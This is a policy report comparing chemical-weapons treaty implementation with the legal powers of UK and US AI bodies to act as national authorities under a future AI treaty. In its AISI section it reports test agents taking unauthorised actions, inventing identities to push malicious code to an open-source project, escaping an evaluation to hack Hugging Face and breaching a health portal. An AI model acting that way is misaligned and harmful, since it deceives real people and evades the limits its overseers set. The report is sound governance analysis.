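# Existing national AI bodies as candidate national authorities under an AI treaty

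## What does a treaty's national authority do, and what would one for AI need?

A national authority is the body that a state designates to carry out its treaty duties at home and to deal with the treaty organisation. Treaties that cover private industry depend on such bodies because an international organisation has no police force, no companies register and no right of its own to enter a factory. The authority collects data from firms, uses it to prepare the declarations that the state must submit to the organisation, and secures access for the organisation's inspectors.

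No treaty of this kind covers artificial intelligence. Many states, and the EU, already have a public body that tests, registers or regulates AI models. These include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European Commission's AI Office and China's Cyberspace Administration. Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and India have institutes of their own. If governments agreed to check what AI companies do, these bodies would be the obvious candidates for the job. Whether they could do it depends on what the job involves, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest guide to that.

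### The chemical model

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons but leaves peaceful chemistry legal. Many civilian plants handle substances that could also be used in weapons, so the convention requires monitoring of those plants. This is the job of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose international inspectors check member states' declarations and visit the sites.

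Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass the laws it needs to meet its obligations, including criminal law that binds people and companies on its territory and its own nationals abroad. Each state must also name a national authority, either an existing office or a new one, as the point of contact for the OPCW and other members. Article VI also requires states to make yearly declarations and let inspectors in.

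The convention does not specify what form a national authority must take, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019). The OPCW says the authority can be one or two people in a ministry or a standalone agency, and it can do everything itself or only coordinate other departments. The United States splits the work between two departments. The statute in OpenJurist's *22 USC 6711* designates the State Department as the national authority, while BIS, a bureau of the Commerce Department, hosts and escorts the inspectors.

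Governments have been quicker to name a national authority than to pass the laws that go with it. By July 2025, 192 of the 193 OPCW members had named one, all except Somalia, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only about 130 reported legislation covering all the basic measures, and 118 reported full legal provision for inspectors' access to facilities, up from 95 in 2013. States report these figures themselves, and part of the gap is harmless because a country with no chemical industry to declare has little need of access rules. But some states with declarable plants have not yet reported the measures those plants require. If an AI treaty only required governments to name an authority, nearly all of them could comply without showing that they had the laws to implement it.

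### One declaration, from the plant to The Hague and back

The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* sets thresholds for British plants that use a chemical in part B of Schedule 2, the convention's list of toxic chemicals and precursors that have limited commercial use and could serve as weapons. Above one tonne a year, the operator must file a full declaration for the site. Above ten tonnes, the site also becomes eligible for routine inspection, so a plant that uses 12 tonnes is subject to both rules. A firm below one tonne still reports its quantities, which go into a national total.

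The operator registers on the online database of the UK authority, which is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. After each calendar year, the operator enters the information the convention requires: the site's owner and address; each plant's location (down to the building number), main activities and production capacity; and how much of the chemical was produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purposes. The operator also files a forecast for the year ahead.

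The UK authority gathers returns from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), though only nine filed a full Schedule 2 declaration in 2025. The OPCW advises national authorities to check firms' submissions against other sources and find discrepancies before sending anything abroad. The state has 90 days from the end of the year to submit its declaration. The UK sent its figures for 2024 through the OPCW's secure online exchange on 18 March 2025, and its Schedule 2 forecast for 2026 on 23 September 2025.

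The inspectorate in The Hague uses an algorithm to choose sites based on their risk and the date of their last inspection. It must give the state at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site. The national authority then telephones the company immediately.

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms, describes how an inspection works. An escort team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, meets the inspectors at the airport, opens their mandate and checks their passports and equipment. The inspectors must be at the plant within 12 hours of landing. The company briefs them for up to three hours, since they know little about its processes until then. They walk through the production areas, stores, laboratories and waste treatment, then use the company's records to work out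 a mass balance. Everything that came in over three years has to match what the plant made, used, sold, threw away and lost, and all of it has to match the declaration. The inspectors have 96 hours, unless both sides agree on more.

The company may hide anything unrelated to the convention, a practice known as managed access. It can cover a machine, log off a computer, or let the inspectors choose one filing cabinet out of many. Before the inspectors leave, the authority checks that they have erased their hard drives and are taking no papers without the company's consent. The company sees the draft report and can point out errors and trade secrets in it.

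Small mismatches are common, and the firm corrects them in its next declaration. A more serious outcome is an "uncertainty", which means that the records did not allow a mass balance or the inspectors could not get into a building. Other member states then have reason to think that the country is in breach, and at home the firm faces prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for failing to keep adequate records or refusing access. A government answers to other member states for what a private company does, so the arrangement depends on the government being able to make the company comply.

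A member state can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. According to the guide, no state has ever demanded one.

### What an AI treaty could demand

Diplomacy in late 2026 falls far short of this. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines, The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call,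 but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Like the other two initiatives, it creates no inspectorate.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds another, a "conditional" treaty. The treaty would set a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The proposals in the review do not agree on a threshold, with figures ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

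This plan gives the national body far more responsibility than a chemical authority has. The British chemical authority passes on figures that others come to verify. An AI safety institute in the network would produce the findings itself, and other countries would have to rely on them, because an institute may get the necessary access and security clearance only for models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to recognise each other's results. This arrangement relies heavily on the tests, but the same review cites the UK institute's 2024 warning that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

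*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a much stricter design. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Few governments would sign that today, but the reporting system is worth studying because most of it would work just as well with looser limits.

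Under the draft, a state would report every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, and would include all the training code and an estimate of the computation. A new international agency would have 30 days to respond or ask for more time. If it did neither, the run would count as approved. The agency could also demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

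Separate rules cover hardware. Each state would register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where they exist. States would have 120 days to compile it, then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice.

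The limits on chips and on training work together. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The largest cluster that could stay off the register would therefore have to run continuously for a week to reach 10²² operations, where reporting begins, and for two years to reach the ban. Training faster would require a larger cluster, which would have to be registered. The draft assigns these duties to "each Party", but in practice an office in each country would have to know who owns the chips and who is about to train what.

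Checking the declarations is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would put purpose-built verification hardware into data centres and add a jointly trusted data centre, where both sides could run checks without seeing each other's secrets. The estimate already rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss, so small centres would need monitoring too.

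AI has no ready equivalent of the mass balance, in which a chemical inspector checks declared tonnage against invoices and stock. From a register of chips and their running hours, an inspector could work out the maximum amount of computation that could have taken place, but a cluster that answered customers' questions all year could look much like one that trained an undeclared model. Until the verification hardware exists, inspectors would rely heavily on company records and staff, and on whatever the national authority already knew.

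### Five duties and six tests

Together, the designs give a national authority five duties. It would keep a list of the developers and large computing sites in its country. It would collect their declarations and check them before sending them on. It would test models or be present while others test them. It would also admit and accompany inspectors, and protect the companies' secrets throughout.

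Secrecy would be a bigger problem in AI inspections than in chemical ones. At a chemical plant, much of what is confidential is irrelevant to the inspection and can be covered with a sheet. With AI, the secret is often what the inspectors have come to see: the training code, the data, or the weights, the learned numbers that amount to the model itself. Some tests need only an ordinary user's access, which means typing a question and reading the reply. Others need access to the weights and the freedom to retrain the model, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to reserve those tests for public bodies with security clearance.

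Six tests determine whether an existing body could take on the five duties. The British chemical authority is a useful benchmark, although it does not pass all six.

| Test | What the body would need | The UK's chemical weapons authority |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel information | A legal right to demand documents, data or answers, with a penalty for refusal | Has it, under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 |
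| Power of entry | A legal right to go into premises and examine equipment or records, with or without a warrant | Firms must admit OPCW inspectors, and refusal is an offence |
| Technical staff | People able to check a declaration and to run or witness a model test | Brings in an adviser from the defence laboratory |
| Independence | Findings that neither ministers nor companies can bend | Is part of a ministry |
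| Lawful sharing abroad | A legal basis for giving confidential business information to the inspectorate | Sends declarations to the OPCW; unauthorised disclosure is a crime |
| Coverage of unreleased models | Powers that apply during training and while a model is in use only inside the company | No counterpart; the yearly forecast comes closest |

The first two tests matter most, since a body that works by invitation can report only what companies choose to show it. A company may cooperate well for years and then stop when it has something to hide, which is the situation the treaty is meant to address.

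The chemical weapons system works without independent national authorities because inspectors from The Hague provide an outside check. An AI treaty on the same pattern could work without them too. The conditional treaty could not, because if other countries rely on a national institute's test results as evidence, they will want to know who could have pressured the institute.

A national authority for AI would need powers over unreleased models. Much product law starts to apply when a company puts a product on the market. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, exists well before that, and its developer can use it internally without ever selling it. The draft treaty requires a declaration before training begins, so an authority whose powers started at release would be months late for each model it covered and would never cover models that aren't released.

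## What can the UK AI Security Institute require of AI developers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot require anything of AI developers. It tests some of the most capable models before their public release, but only because the companies agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would require legislation.

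Like the British chemical weapons authority, AISI is a team of officials inside a government department. It began in the science department in 2023 and has since moved to the Cabinet Office. Unlike the chemical weapons authority, it has no powers under an Act of Parliament, so developers can legally refuse its requests.

According to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to be an independent regulator, the government said AISI would become a statutory body, with duties and powers set out in an Act of Parliament. The government said this in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of AI policy. By October 2025 ministers sounded less definite. A peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.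 Under that approach, the financial regulator is responsible for a bank's chatbot, but no regulator is responsible for the model underneath it.

### Testing by agreement

The arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where companies agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons science committee were worried in 2024 by reports that AISI had failed to get access to some of the models.

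Access had improved by July 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that month that AISI was getting recent core frontier models before release from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Meta and xAI were not on the list. When an MP had asked about both companies in January, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government gives no running commentary on the models being tested. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models AISI has missed, and a treaty authority would have to give other governments that information.

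AISI's cyber tests from July 2026 are one example of how it uses its access. Over four days, it carried out 122 runs with AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and act on their own. Some were built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

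AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, eWeek reported, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI would need the developer's help to run a test like this, even on a model already on sale, because ordinary customers cannot switch off the developer's filters. It would not need to see the weights. Some of these agents reached real people and systems even though a government body was testing them. Any future authority that tests models will therefore have to be able to contain them, and it may have incidents of its own to report.

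Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that the developer decides what to do about them. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a company to reduce a risk but cannot require it to.

A company can also choose not to disclose what went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the limits of a cyber evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

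Disclosure can be slow even when it comes. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that an OpenAI agent got into the web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and that the intrusion took months to come to light (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

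The companies' own government asked them to hold the models back, and that request was enough to interrupt the testing. There is no sign that the companies had a dispute with AISI.

A British law would have helped only in part. It would have given the companies a legal reason to keep cooperating, but they would then have had to choose between British law and the wishes of the White House. They would probably have sided with the White House, because most of their staff and computers are in the United States. A treaty that the United States had also joined would help more, because the US government would itself be obliged to let the tests go ahead.

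### The gaps that MPs found

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began a long inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. It first heard from employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI and other matters, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials gave evidence last.

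The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It calls AISI's work invaluable and lists ten gaps in the British framework. Several of them are powers that a treaty authority could hardly do without:

- No law gives the state access to models.
- Developers have no duty to report incidents.
- No public body can restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
- Nobody independent has to verify what companies say about safety.

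The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, so the company's view prevails. It wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

Other bodies had reached similar conclusions earlier in the year. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September, peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

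An emergency power would be of limited use without a right of access to models and a duty on developers to report incidents, because a minister who relied on what developers chose to share would seldom know when to use it. The right of access and the duty to report would be useful to a treaty authority even without a power to stop a release.

The committee admits that British law has limited reach. Most of the firms that develop the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is in London, but it belongs to an American company. The committee therefore wants an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law that would include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It has called for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure such a convention.

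### What ministers say

Throughout 2026 ministers kept the option of legislation open but did not commit to mandatory testing. Narayan told MPs in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

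The tone was firmer by 12 October, when Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan drew a parallel with the factory inspectorate of 1833, saying that Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state had no inspectors to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count, but no law to enforce.

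The main argument for caution is that Britain depends on other countries' models and could lose access to them if it made demands that the United States did not. Smith (2026) makes this argument in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published in the online magazine UnHerd. It is based partly on research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

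Those numbers support the argument less than they first appear to. Britain has no law on frontier models, so such a law cannot have caused the British delays. The EU does have one, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. A strict British testing law might still cause more trouble than the EU's rules have, particularly if developers had to wait for AISI to finish testing before releasing a model. But the argument is about rules that Britain makes alone. Under a treaty covering the developers' home countries, a company could not escape the checks by skipping the British market.

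The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took up the subject before the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. Burnham set out the thinking behind the planned Manchester Compact in four principles:

1. People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
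3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the labs.
4. Governments should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while they reduce the risks.

The second and third principles cover much of what the business committee found missing. Byrne welcomed them but asked whether the companies would follow them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that conversations with the leading labs, including Anthropic, had shown that some people there wanted governments to intervene. The principles, which Burnham called the start of a conversation, give AISI no new powers.

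### What the cyber bill would add

The closest thing to a new power is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services and their suppliers. The government tabled an amendment on AI to the bill on 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech.

Narayan described the changes in fairly modest terms, saying they would help to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, reduce AI-driven risk in essential services, and make sure that someone could properly review serious AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* similarly reports that the government would be better able to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry. The bill would limit which countries could receive the information.

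Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly. On this reading, the government would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. The law would reach foreign developers, wherever they were, through their customers. If a British energy company or data centre used a developer's model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. So could a developer that had released a model's weights for anyone to download, if an essential service built something on them.

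A power to review incidents would let the British state investigate and obtain evidence only after something had gone wrong. A treaty's declarations and routine inspections would fall due even without an incident, so the clause would support them only if it is as broad as Smith believes.

Even then, much would depend on the secondary legislation. Baker told Muncaster that mandatory incident reporting would work only if the government chose well which organisations to cover and how to define "frontier" and "incident". The July tests show how hard it is to define an incident, because most people would want to know about an agent that invented online identities even if it failed to deceive anyone and did no damage.

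Both accounts give the powers to the government, not to AISI specifically. AISI would probably supply the expertise, since few other officials could examine a frontier model, but it would work under someone else's authority.

The bill is close to the end of its passage through Parliament. Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the AI clause. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and still described the bill as proposed legislation on 28 November.

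AISI currently fails the test of having power to compel information. If the bill becomes law, ministers should at least be able to demand answers about serious incidents in essential services. That would be an improvement, but still much less power than the chemical authority has.

### Models before release

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and then published it. In those parts, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) says that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The directors do not know how far this will go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believe, while remaining "highly uncertain",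 that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, potentially causing serious harm.

Burnham told MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself seemed to have come much closer in recent months, and cited the letter as one reason for speaking out. AISI has influence at the top of government. But the letter is about work done inside the companies, often months before a release, and AISI has no right to see any of it. The business committee's list of gaps includes insufficient controls on training and on the use of models inside a company before release.

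AISI's access to unreleased models is better in practice than in law. It regularly sees models from three leading developers before release, and it can test them with the safeguards off. A treaty authority would need that kind of experience. But these are models that companies are about to release. A company that keeps its best model for its own use has no launch, and so no obvious point at which to involve AISI. Placing experts inside the labs, as Burnham suggests, could help because they might see a model while the company was still training it. The companies would have to agree to let the experts in, unless Parliament gave the experts a right to be there.

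## What can the US federal government compel AI developers to disclose?

The US federal government can force AI developers to hand over information in several ways. CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, has none of these powers, and no federal rule requires developers to report regularly on what they are training.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*, 2025). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it was renamed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The abbreviation CAISI is still in common use.

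The office's name has been easy to change because Congress has never established the office by law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes CAISI as an entity that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created within the department. Congress funds it, but no statute defines its duties or anyone's obligations to it.

Developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have made agreements since. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the section describing the last three agreements from its website in May 2026 without explanation. It also points out that nobody at the companies, or elsewhere in the federal government, is legally required to listen to CAISI.

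CAISI's legal position is therefore no stronger than that of the UK's AISI. But most of the leading developers are American companies, so other parts of the US government have powers over them that the UK lacks.

### Voluntary review before release

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity in early June 2026. It asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised a framework for the testing in August but had not published it by 10 September.

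ABC News reported that Trump also asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that by November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then asked frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

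The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring government approval before release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does. Transformer reported that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that turned down a review would have to consider what else the government could do to it, such as imposing export controls like those on Anthropic's models in 2026.

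Pressure of this kind can lead developers to let a government examine a model, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty declaration. Other member states would want to know what American companies must report and what happens if they refuse, and they could not learn either from an unpublished framework. The pressure also depends on the sitting president, who could stop applying it without telling anyone.

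### The survey power in the Defense Production Act

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that is the closest the United States has come to treaty-style declarations. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, records and sworn testimony from any person, and inspect books, premises and property, when this is necessary to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

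President Joe Biden used this power in an executive order on AI in October 2023. Companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the government four things:

- what training they were doing or planning
- how they protected it from theft and tampering
- who owned and held the model's weights
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful.

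Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports.

The proposed rule, which BIS published in September 2024, would have required companies to report every quarter whether they had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one in the next six months. They would also have had to report whether they had, or planned to acquire in that time, a cluster with fast links between its chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

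These thresholds are much higher than those in the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site. A cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second is about 100,000 H100 processors, while the draft would require registration of any cluster of more than 16. At full speed, the larger cluster would reach the reporting threshold for training runs, 10²⁶ operations, in less than 12 days. The draft would require reports on runs ten thousand times smaller. But the numbers would be easy to change, and the rest of the rule (advance notice, a fixed timetable, follow-up questions) is close to what a treaty authority would need.

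BIS never finalised its proposed reporting rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers but left the Defense Production Act unchanged. A later president could give the same instruction without going to Congress if section 705 of the Act was in force.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act may no longer be in force. It expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2018 renewal ran only until 30 September 2025. A survey issued under it in December 2026 would be lawful only if Congress had extended the power to cover that date. A state that owes an AI inspectorate annual declarations should not rely on a power that can lapse this way, just as a state would not want to rely on one for its annual declarations to the OPCW.

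The act's purpose is a further difficulty. The Commerce Department could reasonably argue that it needs to know what AI companies are training in order to judge what they could supply to the armed forces. That argument would be harder to make for a declaration meant to show foreign governments that American companies are staying within an agreed limit. Section 705 also keeps confidential answers secret unless the president finds that withholding them would be against the interests of national defence. The president might make that finding for a treaty, but a company that objected would have a good case in court.

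### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and the model's hacking abilities markedly changed how the Trump administration talked about AI risk.

CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the tests made little difference to the decision, which came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

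The department's export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad or shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A licence requirement can therefore affect both an AI company's dealings with customers in other countries and its foreign engineers' access to the technology they work on.

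The act also gives the government ways to get information. A company that wants a licence has to answer the department's questions. Investigators can demand records from anyone subject to the act and subpoena witnesses. A wilful violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are much heavier than those in the Defense Production Act.

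One of the act's stated aims is to help the United States fulfil its international obligations. Export controls could therefore enforce some parts of an AI treaty, such as a ban on sending model weights to a country that has not joined it. They could also show which chips had gone abroad.

Export controls would be of little use for routine declarations. An American company that trained a model in Texas, with American staff and for its own use, would export nothing, so it would have no reason to apply for a licence. The chips in its data centre would not appear in any export record either. The controls on Mythos and Fable show that the US government can block a model quickly once it knows about it, but a declaration has to come earlier, when the government may not know that the model exists.

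### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was the most recent agency to use compulsory powers to investigate AI safety. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

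If a company refuses such a demand, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and a company that defies the order is in contempt. British MPs found roughly this power missing when they asked who could make a developer report an incident.

The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising safeguards that a company does not have or exposing customers to harm they could not avoid. Those categories are much less likely to cover a company that trains a dangerous model, keeps it for internal use and makes no promises about it. An FTC investigation also starts from a suspicion, whereas a treaty would require a declaration from every company above the threshold, including those with no record of wrongdoing.

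Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file annual or special reports about their business, even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. A company that fails to file can face a fine for each day it is late. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. In the 1970s it required several hundred large manufacturers to report every year on each of their lines of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme.

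An annual FTC report on frontier AI is possible, and might be the quickest way for a willing administration to start collecting data without a new law. The FTC would have to connect its questions to consumer protection or competition, which it could probably do for questions about safety testing or about which companies control the most computing power. It would struggle to explain why it needed the serial number of every chip in a building, or 30 days' warning of a training run. It also probably has few staff who could tell whether the answers were right.

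### Four bills

Four proposals in Congress would change what the government can demand. The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it was one of 11 AI bills to clear committee over the summer, and none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

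It is also the weakest of the four. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and task it with making voluntary testing agreements. It would expressly deny the director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. The section that creates the centre would expire after five years.

One clause would hinder a treaty authority by barring federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the centre. This makes sense in a voluntary system, because companies will share more if they know that nobody can use the information against them. Under a treaty, though, a company could hand over proof that it had broken a limit, and the government could not act on it.

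According to Hashim and colleagues, the other three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is still a discussion draft.

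| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers would have to do | Nothing, unless they sign an agreement | Report incidents and undergo outside audits, in the July version | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards and report incidents |
| Who would check the models | CAISI, by agreement | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
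| What the government could do | Nothing new | Block a dangerous model | Refuse approval | Impose civil penalties and block a release |
| Models that a company keeps for itself | Only if the company agrees | Under the July version, the government could suspend development | The approval requirement applies to release | Tests before internal use |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have been useful to a treaty authority in some ways. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers both the development and deployment of frontier AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the bill, describes several tiers of developers and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the 2024 rule. According to Policy Gradients, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model's development in some circumstances. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least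 prescriptive of the three stronger bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

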